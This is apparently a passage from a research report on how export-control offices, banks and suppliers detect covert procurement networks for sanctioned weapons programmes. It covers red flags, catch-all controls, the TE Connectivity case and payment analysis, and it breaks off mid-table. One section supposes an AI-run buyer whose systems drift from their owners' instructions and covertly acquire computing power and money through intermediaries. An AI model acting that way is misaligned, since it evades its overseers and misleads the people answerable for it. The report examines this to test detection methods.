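# Detecting covert procurement networks, and whether the same methods would find an AI-run buyer

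## What covert procurement networks are and who looks for them

A covert procurement network is a set of people and companies that acquires goods for a buyer who could not obtain them openly. The buyer is typically a state under sanctions, or the agency that runs such a state's nuclear, missile or drone programme. The goods are mostly industrial products that are also sold for ordinary uses, such as valves, pressure gauges, machine tools, composite materials and microchips. Several kinds of government office look for these networks, as do banks, manufacturers and a few private investigators. Most of them see only a small part of any one purchase.

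Detecting these networks is hard because a single transaction rarely looks like a crime. Albright, Stricker and Wood (2013) stress in *Future World of Illicit Nuclear Trade* that the goods are not contraband in themselves and that the networks are not standard criminal networks. The same type of pressure gauge can be used in a chip factory or a uranium enrichment plant, for example. An investigator therefore has to find out who is buying it and why, and the network is set up to give false information about both.

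### Why a weapons programme buys abroad

*Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*, by Albright, Brannan and Stricker, finds that almost all of the roughly two dozen countries that pursued or obtained nuclear weapons in the fifty years before 2013 depended heavily on foreign supplies. The usual reason is that a country's own industry cannot make parts precisely enough. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a set of case studies, describes Iraq's secret programme of the late 1980s to build gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that a bomb needs. The programme's leaders realised early that Iraqi industry had this weakness, and they planned their foreign purchases around it.

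The same problem arises with missile electronics. Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that documents weapons recovered from war zones, examined the remains of a North Korean ballistic missile that hit Kharkiv, Ukraine, in January 2024. It identified more than 290 components, all foreign-made. The organisation has found no evidence that North Korea makes its own microchips for weapons (Hayes and Conflict Armament Research, *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine*, 2025). The researcher Daniel Salisbury likewise says that the country still relies on imports for its weapons programmes (quoted in RUSI, *North Korea 'Shopping for Mass Destruction', Expert Warns*, 2024).

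Dependence on foreign parts varies, though, and it can fall. In one Russian Kh-69 cruise missile recovered in August 2024, 29% of the components dated 2021 were Russian, compared with 94% of those dated 2024. This is only one missile, and Hayes and Conflict Armament Research found far more foreign parts in the drones that Russia uses in much larger numbers. Still, a programme that learns to make its own parts or settles for a simpler design makes fewer purchases that could be detected.

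### From manufacturer to end user

Most items these programmes seek are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and weapons uses. The EU's legal definition covers software and technology as well as physical items, according to EUR-Lex's summary *Dual use export controls*.

Suppose an enrichment plant needs several hundred pressure gauges of a quality no domestic firm can match. In the pattern Albright and colleagues compiled from known cases, the programme's engineers give a shopping list to a state procurement organisation. That organisation hires a domestic trading company, which hires another trading company or a broker abroad. The foreign company asks suppliers for price quotations. It often writes to many suppliers at once, or to several subsidiaries of the same manufacturer, hoping that one will sell.

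The gauges travel the other way, starting with the manufacturer, which sells them to a distributor that stocks them for many customers. The distributor sells a batch to a front company, which uses a real or apparent business to hide who it is buying for. To get the gauges, the front company signs a statement of their end use and end user, meaning what will happen to them and who will finally hold them. It names a civilian firm with a believable need. A freight forwarder, which arranges transport for other companies, sends the shipment to a large port or a free-trade zone, where controls are often looser. There the labels and papers change, and the gauges leave for the enrichment plant. The payment crosses several borders and passes through more than one bank, because a legitimate supplier expects to be paid in the normal way.

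Diversion means passing lawfully sold goods to a forbidden end user or end use. Everyone who handles the goods between the maker and the final user is an intermediary, and many intermediaries don't know that the goods are being diverted. Representatives of a Malaysian factory that made centrifuge parts for the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan said they believed the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai (Laufer 2005, *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology*).

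Investigators rarely trace a real procurement chain from end to end. Conflict Armament Research traced two components from North Korean missiles to one European company, which had exported them legally to a distributor in Hong Kong. One component left Europe in December 2017, a month after it was made. The reported customers were three wholesalers in China, one of which had taken part in China–North Korea trade shows since at least 2009. The wholesalers are the last known holders, and how the components got from them to the missile factory is unknown.

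The same investigators have traced hundreds of supply chains. Diversion typically happened at the distributors or further down the chain, and many of the chains ran through the same handful of large distributors. These distributors are a chokepoint, a stage of supply with so few sellers or routes that watching it covers most of the trade. Hayes and Conflict Armament Research also found that most intermediaries had no direct link to the Russian, Iranian or North Korean authorities. They were local distributors and online retailers selling for a profit, so a list of known state agents would not include most of them.

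The layers protect the people at the centre. In Iran's networks, foreign middlemen make the purchases and take most of the legal risk, and Albright and colleagues write that Iran has often treated them as expendable. North Korea runs a more centralised operation and has often used its own embassy officials. In either case, the person a supplier deals with may know very little, and if that person is arrested, the buyer may need only a few months to find a replacement.

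### Companies that hide a buyer

A shell company is a registered company with no operations of its own. FATF and Egmont Group's *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) contrasts it with a front company, which is a fully functioning business with the characteristics of a legitimate one. (The Financial Action Task Force, or FATF, sets international standards against money laundering; the Egmont Group is an association of national financial intelligence units.) Writers on procurement use the terms more loosely. Albright and colleagues, for example, describe front companies that are little more than a postal address and frequently change their names.

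A working front company is harder for an investigator to detect than a shell company. A shell has no staff, stock or customers, which a check can reveal, while a working front can hide a few forbidden purchases among many legitimate ones for a long time. In a January 2024 indictment, US prosecutors alleged that four Chinese nationals had used front companies in China to send American electronics to Iranian military bodies from May 2007 until at least July 2020.

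Either kind of company has a beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls it. FATF recommends that countries keep accurate registers of these owners. But BNN Bloomberg's *Financial crime watchdog calls for countries to come clean on shell companies* (2025) reported that the United States and Switzerland had both loosened their transparency rules that year.

### Export controls and sanctions

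Two bodies of law apply to these purchases, export controls and sanctions. Export controls require a seller to get a licence before sending certain listed items abroad. Catch-all controls extend this requirement to unlisted goods if the seller knows, or has reason to know, that the end use or end user is forbidden. Sanctions apply to persons and payments, so they can forbid a bank to move money for a named company whatever that company is buying. Designation means officially naming a person or company on a sanctions or export-control list, and it binds only those who are subject to that list.

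A French case in FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) shows why this last point matters. Two French companies bought foreign electronic components and resold them through an intermediary in the Middle East or North Africa to a Russian company under American sanctions. The United States put both French companies and their beneficial owner on its sanctions list, but the European Union did not. France's financial intelligence unit, Tracfin, led an effort that froze €1 million of their assets, then worked with French banks to restrict funds on the ground that the Russian company probably still controlled one of the two firms. The scheme also involved transferring ownership to the owner's wife, who was not under sanctions. French officials said the main difficulty was the mismatch between the American and European lists, since money can leave a country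 while its authorities look for a legal basis to hold it.

### What each agency can see

No single body sees a whole chain. The division runs roughly as follows:

- Export-control offices see licence applications and the end-user statements that come with them, but not the sales for which nobody applied.
- Customs services see the declared contents, value and destination of a shipment, and can open the container to check.
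- Financial intelligence units, which receive banks' reports of suspicious transactions, see accounts and payments but often learn little about the goods, because a wire transfer typically carries little information about its purpose.
- Intelligence services can reach the buyer's side of the chain through informants, intercepted messages and satellites, though they often cannot reveal what they know without exposing how they know it.
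- UN panels and their successors see what governments choose to give them, together with open sources and whatever their own inquiries turn up.
- Private investigators see trade data, company records and recovered weapons, plus the sales records that manufacturers agree to share, since they cannot compel anyone to answer.

The monitoring bodies have changed most in recent years. A UN panel of experts reported twice a year on sanctions against North Korea until its mandate expired on 30 April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal. According to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October. The team has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it. Its report *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions*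 (2026) uses information from member governments and open sources, and the team notified 35 countries before publishing it. FATF calls the loss of the panel a major challenge because many countries had relied on its reports to assess their own risks.

A weakness of financial intelligence is that it relies heavily on reports from banks and other private firms, so an investigation often can't start until one of them notices something odd and reports it. Many governments are also poorly placed to act on these reports. FATF rates only 16% of assessed countries as highly or substantially effective at applying the UN's financial sanctions on proliferation.

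### Where a network shows itself

A covert procurement network has to deal with outsiders to buy anything, even if it can hide its purpose. The first contact is the order, when an unfamiliar company asks for a quotation for a product that may not fit its stated business. The payment follows, and it may come from a third party or through a country with no part in the sale. A change of owner or a sudden rise in imports may also stand out in company and trade records long afterwards.

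Transport also leaves traces. According to FATF, a machine tool passed through three European countries in 2020, with changes of documents along the way, and then through the Middle East to Iran. The product itself may turn up in wreckage with a maker's mark and a date. A network also needs people to sign contracts, open accounts and answer the supplier's telephone calls. More than 50 representatives of North Korean banks were working abroad in mid-2024, despite a UN resolution that required host countries to expel them.

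Evidence from these points differs in timing and strength. Spotting a suspicious order can stop a sale, but the order proves little, since honest customers also write vague enquiries. A chip recovered from a missile proves diversion, but only after the missile has been used. It is unknown how many networks escape detection at every point, and Albright and colleagues concede that no one knows how many nuclear procurement operations exist.

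### A buyer run by AI

This report also covers whether the same methods would find an AI-run buyer, meaning an organization in which AI systems make most of the purchasing and other operating decisions, whoever owns it on paper. Such a buyer would seek different things than a missile programme does, namely computing power, money and services. Like a sanctioned state, it might get them through layers of intermediaries because suppliers who knew the real customer would refuse or ask questions.

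Some existing detection methods would work on an AI-run buyer with little change, because an order or a payment leaves a trace whether a person or a program made it. Other methods rely on there being a person at the end of the chain. A beneficial owner is by definition a human being, and an informant is someone who knows what the organization is doing and can be persuaded to talk.

How much that assumption matters depends on whose purposes the AI systems are serving. If the systems act within their owners' instructions, the owners know what the purchases are for, or at least set the aim, whether the firm is honest or its owners told the systems to conceal the customer. An investigator who identifies those owners can question and, if necessary, prosecute them. If the organization has drifted from its owners' instructions, it buys for purposes they did not set and may not know about. The owner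 named on the company register could be genuine and answer every question honestly, yet still give a false account of what the organization was buying and why. Such an owner would be more like the Malaysian factory than an Iranian procurement officer, but would have better access to the accounts and a strong interest in reading them.

The boundary between the two cases is blurred. If an owner tells an AI system to obtain computing power as cheaply as possible and asks nothing further, the system may make purchases that the owner neither ordered nor ruled out.

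## Screening orders at the supplier

The seller is the first outsider with a chance to detect a covert procurement network, and can refuse to ship the order. But the seller is a private firm that wants the business, and the person reading the enquiry is usually a sales clerk rather than an investigator. Export-control law therefore sets out what sellers must check and when they must ask for more information.

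In the United States the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers these rules. An American seller classifies the goods, compares the parties' names with government lists, looks for red flags and tries to resolve any it finds. It then ships, refuses or applies for a licence.

### Classifying the goods and checking the names

A product's classification determines whether it needs a licence for the stated destination, whoever is buying. American sellers look the product up in the Commerce Control List. Products that fall under US rules but are not on that list are labelled EAR99, after the Export Administration Regulations, and usually ship without a licence. Licence requirements can change without the seller noticing. BIS describes how the company Integra kept shipping EAR99 transistors to Russian customers after the transistors began to need a licence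 in February 2023. Integra had no procedure for reviewing rule changes and found the mistake only in October.

The EU's sanctions on Russia identify many goods by customs code. These codes exist for trade statistics, and one object can fit several of them. *EU Technology-Trade Sanctions on Russia*, a 2025 report by B4Ukraine, a coalition of civil-society groups, describes an Italian shipment of machine-tool parts to a Russian defence supplier in August 2022. The exporter declared the parts under six codes, only one of which was on an EU sanctions list at the time. This may have been innocent, since a pump inside a machine tool is both a pump and a machine-tool part.

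Name screening is quick because software does most of it, but it finds only parties that a government has already identified. The main American list is the Entity List, which covers foreign parties to whom exports need a licence, in many cases regardless of the item. Screening against it can miss a listed company's unlisted subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its list controls to certain companies owned by listed ones, but it suspended the rule two months later. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. According to the law firm Blank Rome, the controls generally apply only to the listed parties themselves during the suspension. A seller dealing with an unlisted subsidiary should still look for signs that the goods will go to the parent.

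### Red flags

A red flag is a fact about an order or customer that obliges the seller to ask more questions before shipping. BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, lists 29 red flags, one of which belongs to the suspended Affiliates Rule. The first twelve apply to any product. BIS gives little explanation for them, but the reasoning is not hard to infer.

| Red flag | Why it helps to separate a diverter from an ordinary buyer |
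|---|---|
| The customer is reluctant to discuss the end use | An ordinary buyer gets better advice by explaining; a front company has to invent an answer |
| The product does not fit the customer's business, such as lasers for a small bakery | The hidden buyer's needs determine the order, and the front's business is only a cover |
| The product is too advanced for the destination country | The goods probably have to travel on to be of any use |
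| The customer has little or no business background | Networks replace exposed companies with new ones |
| The customer offers cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance | Financing brings in a lender who asks questions |
| The customer does not know how the product performs but still wants it | The customer is working from someone else's shopping list |
| The customer declines routine installation, training or maintenance | A visiting technician would see where the product is |
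| Delivery dates are vague or the destination is out of the way | A factory has a production schedule; a middleman may be waiting for instructions |
| A freight forwarder is the final destination | Forwarders move goods and do not use them |
| The shipping route is abnormal | A detour costs money, so someone gains from it, perhaps by changing the papers on the way |
| The packaging does not suit the stated transport or destination | The customer may have specified it for the real journey |
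| The customer is evasive about whether the goods will stay in the country | An honest buyer usually knows, and the licence may depend on the answer |

None of these flags proves that an order is illicit. An honest start-up can also lack a business background, and a firm with a trade secret may be vague about what it is making. BIS gives no figures for how often honest customers raise each flag, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

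The other flags are narrower, and two of them concern parts for military and space equipment. The first is an order for more parts than the destination country could use, such as enough to service a hundred machines in a country known to have two. The second is any sign that the parts may go on to a country under an American arms embargo.

Eight more warning signs deal with advanced chips and supercomputers. Some compare the customer's account of itself with other evidence. A plant may order tools more advanced than its own production needs, or deny making advanced chips while ordering tools used almost only for them. It may be connected by a bridge or tunnel to a plant that does make them. Its company's website may have advertised advanced chipmaking before 7 October 2022, when US controls on it began and the company had less reason to hide it. Other signs depend on what the seller already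 knows, such as a customer's work for supercomputer builders in embargoed countries or its plans to make restricted products. One concerns a contract chipmaker's order for a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. Under the last, which is closer to a legal presumption, the seller should suspect that US rules cover certain foreign-made chipmaking tools if they contain any integrated circuit.

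Service requests can also reveal a covert buyer, because the goods are already in use. BIS flags requests to maintain a machine altered for a more advanced purpose, and orders or service requests for items whose licence history is uncertain. Two flags suggest that a new customer may be the successor to a listed company, because it shares senior managers with that company or wants a product designed for it. Another covers computing services for training certain AI models. The flag closest to the ordinary procurement chain is an order for goods whose final owner is uncertain, such as chipmaking equipment for a distributor that has no factory.

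An American seller may rely on what a customer says, and has no general duty to investigate further, unless there is a red flag. If there is one, the seller must ask about the end use, the end user and the final country, and weigh the answers. It may ship if the answers explain the red flag. Otherwise it should refuse the order or put the facts to BIS, typically in a licence application. A seller cannot avoid this duty by keeping itself ignorant, for example by telling sales staff to stop customers from mentioning the end use. BIS calls this self-blinding and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. What one employee knows may also count as the firm's knowledge.

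### Catch-all controls and what counts as knowing

No control list can include everything a weapons programme buys, so catch-all controls extend to unlisted items, depending on what the seller knows. Red flags have legal force mainly because of these controls. One American catch-all requires a licence for any item under US rules, even ordinary wire, if the seller knows it is for a rocket or drone in certain countries, including China, and cannot determine the rocket or drone's range.

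The American regulations, as quoted in BIS (2024) guidance to industry, define knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer this awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning them. The definition puts no number on "high". The lawyer Michael Huneke writes in Bloomberg Law's *Export Controls ‘Loopholes’ Are a Risky Path for Trade Compliance* (2024) that the wording dates from 1996. He compares it to American law on foreign bribery, where the same standard has let the authorities punish companies that ignored the risk of a middleman paying bribes. A seller that ships despite an unexplained red flag may therefore count as knowing about a diversion it never confirmed.

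European law is less strict. Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) requires a licence for unlisted dual-use goods if the authorities have informed the exporter that the goods are or may be for a forbidden use. An exporter who is "aware" of such a use but has not been informed must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. Each member state may also require one where the exporter merely has "grounds for suspecting" a forbidden use. Apart from weapons of mass destruction and their missiles, the forbidden uses are mainly military ones in countries under an arms embargo. These are limited to building goods into military items, equipping the production of such items and supplying unfinished products to plants that make them. The American rule for Russia also covers sales to any military end user.

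B4Ukraine argues that the awareness test is too narrow for parts with many uses. Its best example is a European manufacturer of an unlisted navigation component that investigators had found in downed Russian surveillance drones since 2016. Researchers told the company about these finds in 2019, and its own records showed that it had sold the part to a Russian distributor, ostensibly for "educational" purposes. The distributor was a longstanding defence ministry contractor and had been under American sanctions since 2016. The company sold it dozens more in 2020 and 2021, when the distributor's lists of intended end users included Russia's leading maker of armed drones. Some of these end users also made civilian products, so the company could arguably say it never knew that any particular shipment had a military purpose. That argument would be much weaker under the American test, because the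 2019 warning alone was a red flag that the company had to resolve.

The coalition is mistaken on one point, however. It could not identify any member state that had adopted the lower "grounds for suspecting" test, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Information Note* (2026) lists sixteen of the 27, with Belgium applying it only in part. The *Information Note* (2022) listed eight. Some of the increase may reflect changes in reporting, since Italy was listed as not using the test in 2022 but now cites a decree in force since 2018. The Netherlands was listed as using the test in 2022 but no longer is, and Germany, France, Spain and Poland do not use it either. The criticism therefore still applies to Germany, the source of a significant share of the European machine tools that reach Russia.

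The main argument for the narrower clause is that it burdens honest exporters less. In 2016 the European Commission proposed a general duty to investigate customers, but member states removed it. A 2018 working paper for their negotiations argued that the burden should be proportionate and that companies already had their own compliance programmes. The question may reopen, because the Commission's *Report highlights EU’s continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026) announced an evaluation of the whole regulation.

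### Warnings and watchlists

Sellers also receive information that they could not get from an order. The 2024 BIS guidance describes four kinds of private warning about parties that are not on its public lists but may be diverting goods.

| Warning | What it contains | What the recipient has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier-list letter | Foreign parties that BIS suspects of diversion, including some the recipient may never have dealt with | Check their orders for red flags and resolve any before shipping |
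| Project Guardian request | A party or product to look out for | Refuse or suspend a matching order and contact the local enforcement office; resolve the red flag before going ahead |
| Red-flag letter | An existing customer that may have unlawfully passed on the same type of item before | Find positive evidence that the customer has stopped, and keep a record; otherwise refuse or apply for a licence |
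| "Is informed" letter | Specific exports or activities that now need a licence | Apply for the licence; going ahead without one is a violation |

Only the last of these creates a licence requirement by itself. But a seller who has received a red-flag letter will find it hard to deny awareness of a high probability, and BIS treats shipping with the flag unresolved as an aggravating factor. The law firm WilmerHale calls the letters "grey area" restrictions because they bind the firms that receive them while competitors remain free to sell. A network that one supplier turns away can try another that got no letter. By the time of the guidance, BIS had sent lists of more than 600 suspect parties to more than 20 American companies. The BIS (2024) announcement was still on the agency's website in August 2026, but that does not show how many letters BIS now sends.

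For Russia there is also a public list of goods to watch. BIS's *Common High Priority Items List (CHPL)* (2024), drawn up with the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, has 50 six-digit customs codes in four tiers:

- The first tier is four codes for integrated circuits, which Russia needs for precision-guided weapons, does not make itself and can get from few manufacturers.
- The second has five codes for other electronics, including navigation equipment, that Russia may partly make but prefers to import.
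- The third covers electronic parts with more suppliers (sixteen codes) and mostly mechanical ones such as bearings (nine).
- The fourth covers equipment for making and testing electronics (eleven codes) and computer-controlled machine tools and their parts (five).

A clerk who doesn't know that missiles use capacitors can look up the part's customs code on the list and take more care with the order. The list was still on the BIS website in mid-2026. Since December 2024, EU law has required exporters of these goods to assess and document the risk of diversion to Russia. The EU added two more codes in May 2025. B4Ukraine objects that the law leaves the specific checks to guidance.

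BIS also encourages sellers of these goods to screen customers against the Trade Integrity Project, a database run by the Open-Source Centre in Britain. It lists companies in third countries that, according to public trade data, have shipped high-priority goods to Russia since 2023. A match is a reason to look for red flags but does not prohibit the sale. WilmerHale notes that the database covers only the first tier and the machine tools, and that the project acknowledges its data may contain errors. The database also would not include a front company set up last month.

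### One order from enquiry to decision

Suppose an American firm makes satellite navigation receivers for farm machinery. A trading company in Central Asia asks for 3,000 of them. The receivers are unlisted and need no licence for that country, but they would need one for Russia, and their customs code is in the second tier of the high-priority list.

The buyer, its director and its forwarder are on no government list. The Trade Integrity Project has no record of them either, but this is weak evidence in their favour because it does not track navigation equipment. The enquiry itself is more concerning, because the buyer is fourteen months old, gives a freight forwarder's warehouse as the final address and declines the free installation help that most customers accept.

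The firm now has to ask the buyer who will use the receivers. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Best Practices to Prevent High-Priority Items From Being Diverted* reports that BIS has published questions and a sample certification form for the nine highest-priority codes, and the firm sends the buyer a similar form. The buyer names a tractor plant. The firm finds the plant's telephone number independently and calls. The plant, which builds about 400 tractors a year, confirms that it has ordered receivers through this buyer and that the forwarder handles its imports.

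That explains the address, but the order is still big enough for more than seven years of production. When the firm asks about this, the buyer says the rest is stock for other customers, whom it cannot name yet. The firm could offer to send 400 receivers directly to the plant. It has no end user for the other 2,600, so it should refuse to supply them or apply for a licence. If it ships everything and the receivers later turn up in Russian drones, its own emails will show what it had reason to suspect. A German firm could not rely on the awareness test in Article 4 either, because the Russia sanctions cover these goods and excuse a seller only if it had no reasonable cause to suspect a breach.

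The firm got this far because the buyer asked for too many receivers. If the buyer had ordered 400, the firm would have approved the sale after the telephone call, regardless of what happened to the goods afterwards.

### The TE Connectivity case

The procedure failed at TE Connectivity, a large company that makes connectors and sensors. In August 2024, BIS (2024) announced that the company would pay $5.8 million over 79 exports to China between 2015 and 2019. The goods, all EAR99, were worth $1.74 million. The company had disclosed the exports itself, which reduced the penalty.

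The settlement was only partly a use of the catch-all controls, though Huneke reads it as one. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* alleges 79 violations, of which 74 concerned customers on the Entity List. Selling them any item under US rules required a licence, whatever its use. The other five concerned the end use alone. They were shipments of wire for drones, worth $34,508.60, or about 2% of the total value.

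The case is also not a clear test of the knowledge standard. B4Ukraine cites a US congressional investigation from December 2024 that found BIS had never brought a case on the "high probability" threshold. BIS did use that threshold here, in 54 of the 79 charges. But it also alleged that salespeople in China knew who some of the real customers were, which would meet a stricter test, and the case settled, so no judge had to rule on the standard.

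According to BIS, the salespeople referred to Chinese military customers by number to hide them from compliance staff in the United States. Distributors put other companies' names on the end-use certificates or mixed restricted orders with legitimate ones. The salespeople gave distributors the names of end users that the compliance office had already approved, and they did this for lawful orders too, to speed up approval. One Hong Kong distributor called a military aerodynamics centre "Mianyang" for years and arranged for TE's account manager to meet the centre's staff in hotels near the site.

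The centre's name appeared in distributors' reports to the sales staff, but the team that screened orders looked only at the certificates, one transaction at a time. In two other sales, the distributor openly gave the end user as "NPU North West Poly Tech University". The Entity List had the university under four similar names, but TE's screening missed it. The first investigation began in 2017 after allegations reached the company's internal reporting system. The second followed in 2019, when the Hong Kong distributor accidentally revealed the deception in an email and asked two sales employees to help conceal it. One of them reported the request instead.

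### Should distributors carry the duty?

A seller can normally check only its direct customer and must rely on that customer for information about later buyers. Diversion typically happens at the distributors or further down the supply chain. When a distributor buys for stock, there may not be an end user to name yet.

One proposal is that distributors should do the checking, since they deal with the next buyer. Many already have to, at least on paper. US export rules also cover re-export from one foreign country to another, so an American component remains controlled after a foreign distributor buys it. BIS says that distributors, resellers and freight forwarders should also take measures against diversion. Relying on distributors would help with honest ones that have never looked closely at their customers, but not with one like TE's in Hong Kong, which knew the end user and falsified the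 certificates.

Manufacturers could instead require distributors to report whom they sell to. The European navigation company did this, but it kept selling after it received the names. A reporting requirement does little unless the manufacturer also has a duty to read the reports and act on them. EU law did not impose that duty for that product at the time.

Governments would also have to check the distributors, and they have little capacity to do so. The congressional investigation that B4Ukraine cites found that BIS had eleven staff for checks on diversion abroad. In 2022 and 2023 they carried out five checks in Armenia and none in Georgia, though BIS had publicly identified both countries as diversion hubs.

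## Searching payment, trade and company records

A seller sees only its own orders, but a front company also leaves bank payment records, customs declarations at each border and an entry in a company register. An analyst who can search many of these records at once may notice a pattern that no single seller could, such as five buyers with the same director or a small country whose imports of bearings suddenly quadruple.

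An analyst can start searching these records without an informant or a seized cargo, but still needs some idea of what to look for, usually a product, a route or a company that someone has already exposed.

### Banks' suspicious activity reports

A bank or other financial firm files a confidential suspicious activity report to tell the authorities about a transaction that may involve a crime. The report lists the people, companies, amounts and dates involved, and explains why the firm found the activity odd. American firms send their reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury's financial intelligence unit. They filed 4.7 million in fiscal year 2024, according to ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN releases figures on BSA filings* (2025).

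Very few of these reports concern weapons procurement. The authorities ask banks to include a set phrase in the relevant ones so that they are easier to find. In November 2023 FinCEN and BIS introduced one for suspected export-control evasion anywhere in the world. FinCEN (2026) asks for another in reports on Iran's Revolutionary Guards, which use networks of shell companies to launder cryptocurrency. These phrases help only if the bank recognises the activity, because a bank that mistakes it for ordinary fraud will file its report without the phrase.

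American law forbids a bank to tell its customer about a report, and journalists and private investigators can't read the reports either. FinCEN lets selected officials search them directly, and these officials ran more than 2.3 million searches in fiscal year 2024, according to FinCEN (2025). Banks may also share information with each other under section 314(b), which could help when a front company has accounts at several banks and each sees only some of its payments. More than 6,100 institutions had registered to share, but only 48,223 of that year's reports, about 1%, mentioned section 314(b).

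Suspicious activity reports usually arrive after the goods have shipped. A US bank generally has 30 days to file after it first detects something suspicious, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect, and it may take years to detect anything.

### What the reports have revealed

FinCEN's *Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data* (September 2023) is the main official study of bank reports on export-control evasion. It covers 333 reports that banks and other firms filed between June 2022 and July 2023 in response to two alerts about Russia. The reports described almost $1 billion in suspicious activity, some of it dating back to April 2016.

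The total is only a rough guide to the size of the trade. It includes attempted payments and may count the same activity more than once, because banks amend earlier reports and file new ones as the activity continues. It may also miss some activity, because FinCEN counted only reports that used the alerts' key phrase.

The addresses also reflect who filed the reports. Of the people and companies named, 976 had addresses in the United States, compared with 322 in Russia, 130 in mainland China and 126 in Hong Kong. American banks know their customers best, and in this trade those customers are often the sellers.

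A change of payer was one of the more useful signs, and a bank can notice it without knowing anything about the goods. An American manufacturer of parts for fluid-transfer systems received payments from Russia from December 2021 until October 2022, when the payments began coming from a company in Central Asia instead. FinCEN found a related pattern in which Central Asian subsidiaries and affiliates of Russian companies bought electronics and aircraft parts from suppliers that had previously dealt with those Russian companies.

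In most cases the payment details did not specify the item, so banks had to work out the customer's industry from their own files, invoices and web searches. A bank may therefore know that a customer makes radio-frequency equipment but not whether a particular payment was for a controlled part, which is what an export-control officer needs to know.

The only public statistic on how useful the reports are to investigators comes from Matthew Axelrod, then the BIS official in charge of export enforcement. He said in 2024 that about 13% of the reports his agency had reviewed had contributed to leads, Entity List cases or other enforcement work (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Asking More of Banking Export Compliance Teams, Senior Official Says*, 2024). The 13% doesn't measure how many reports were correct, because investigators may have lacked the time to follow up a sound report, and some of the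 reports counted added to investigations that were already open.

As of June 2026, the Russian study was still the only one under export-control evasion in FinCEN's list of *Financial Trend Analyses*, but a study of how Iran moves its money has newer figures on procurement.

### Following Iran's payments

FinCEN's *Iranian Shadow Banking* (2025) examines the front companies and money exchangers that Iran uses to reach the dollar system. Analysts started with suspicious activity reports and with other records that US banks supply on payments from certain foreign banks. They kept transactions from 2024 worth at least $500,000, then removed any whose link to Iran they could not corroborate. This left 2,027 transactions worth about $9 billion. Only 166 companies accounted for 95% of the activity.

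Most of the money came from oil sales. About $413 million, or 5% of the total, went to companies that appeared to be buying export-controlled technology for Iran. Shell companies supplied 87% of that $413 million, and the buyers spent it almost exclusively at electronics and technology firms. In one case, a probable shell company in Hong Kong sent about $60 million to eight suspected procurement companies in Oman and Qatar between January and May 2024.

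Companies in the United Arab Emirates took part in transactions worth 71% of the full $9 billion, but the largest share of the procurement money, $182 million, went to Oman. Another $103 million went to Hong Kong and $54 million to mainland China. An analyst who watched only Dubai, the centre of the oil payments, would have missed most of the purchasing.

FinCEN treated recent incorporation, little or no internet presence and large payments with no clear purpose as signs of a shell company. Analysts also looked for companies that shared addresses or trading partners with companies already under sanctions, or had similar names, so the search depended partly on earlier discoveries. The study does not include a count of the transactions that analysts removed, which would have given some idea of how often the banks' suspicions were wrong.

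The $500,000 minimum is better suited to finding payments for oil than payments for parts. The TE Connectivity exports described in the previous section averaged about $22,000 each, so a typical payment for one of them would have been far below the minimum. The study also covers only payments that passed through US banks, and a network that pays a Chinese distributor in yuan may never appear in American records.

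### The abandoned plan for smaller payments

In November 2026 FinCEN withdrew a proposal that would have created more records of small cross-border payments. US financial firms must keep certain records of transfers of $3,000 or more and pass identifying information to the next institution in the chain. In 2020 FinCEN and the Federal Reserve proposed lowering the record-keeping threshold to $250 for transfers that begin or end abroad, and FinCEN proposed the same threshold for passing on information. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported the withdrawal, which took effect on 9 November.

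The agencies had received nearly 3,000 comments, many of them form letters. EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reports objections that the lower threshold would burden small institutions and push people who send money home towards channels with less oversight. The agencies said they withdrew the proposal because of the time that had passed and changes in cryptocurrency markets and law.

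The withdrawal probably matters little for industrial parts, since a payment for a batch of gauges or chips will normally exceed $3,000. It matters more for samples, web hosting, company registration fees and other small purchases that could connect a front company to the people running it. But under the plan, the banks would have held the extra records, so FinCEN would have had no new data to search, and an investigator would have needed a reason to ask for them.

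### Customs and shipment data

A customs declaration usually gives the sender, recipient, product code, value, weight, origin and destination. Customs officers can often see it before the goods cross the border, so it is much more timely than a bank report. Outsiders see less. Some countries release shipment records, which commercial firms collect and sell, but many others publish only national totals, often a month or more later.

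The largest public collection of trade totals is Comtrade, a United Nations database. It has monthly figures by six-digit product code, the same level of detail as the high-priority list for Russia. Barbaglia, Croux and Wilms (2022), in *Detecting Anti-dumping Circumvention*, counted about 1.7 million flows a month across 205 reporting countries, where a flow is one product going from one country to another. The data do not include company names. False product codes and destinations enter the data unless a customs officer corrects them, and smuggled goods are missing.

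Trade data is also missing for some of the most important countries. North Korea does not publish trade statistics, and Russia stopped publishing detailed ones in 2022. Analysts estimate both countries' imports from the exports their trading partners report.

### Mirror statistics

Both countries in a trade normally record it, one as an export and the other as an import. The two figures, known as mirror statistics, rarely match exactly, because exporting countries usually value goods as they leave, while importing countries add freight and insurance. An analyst therefore compares the figures and looks for a gap too large for transport costs to explain, especially one that has recently grown.

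Suppose country A makes precision bearings and bans their export to country C. Country B lies between them and has no ban. The figures below are invented and assume that transport adds 6%.

| Bearings sent from A to B | Year before the ban | Year after the ban |
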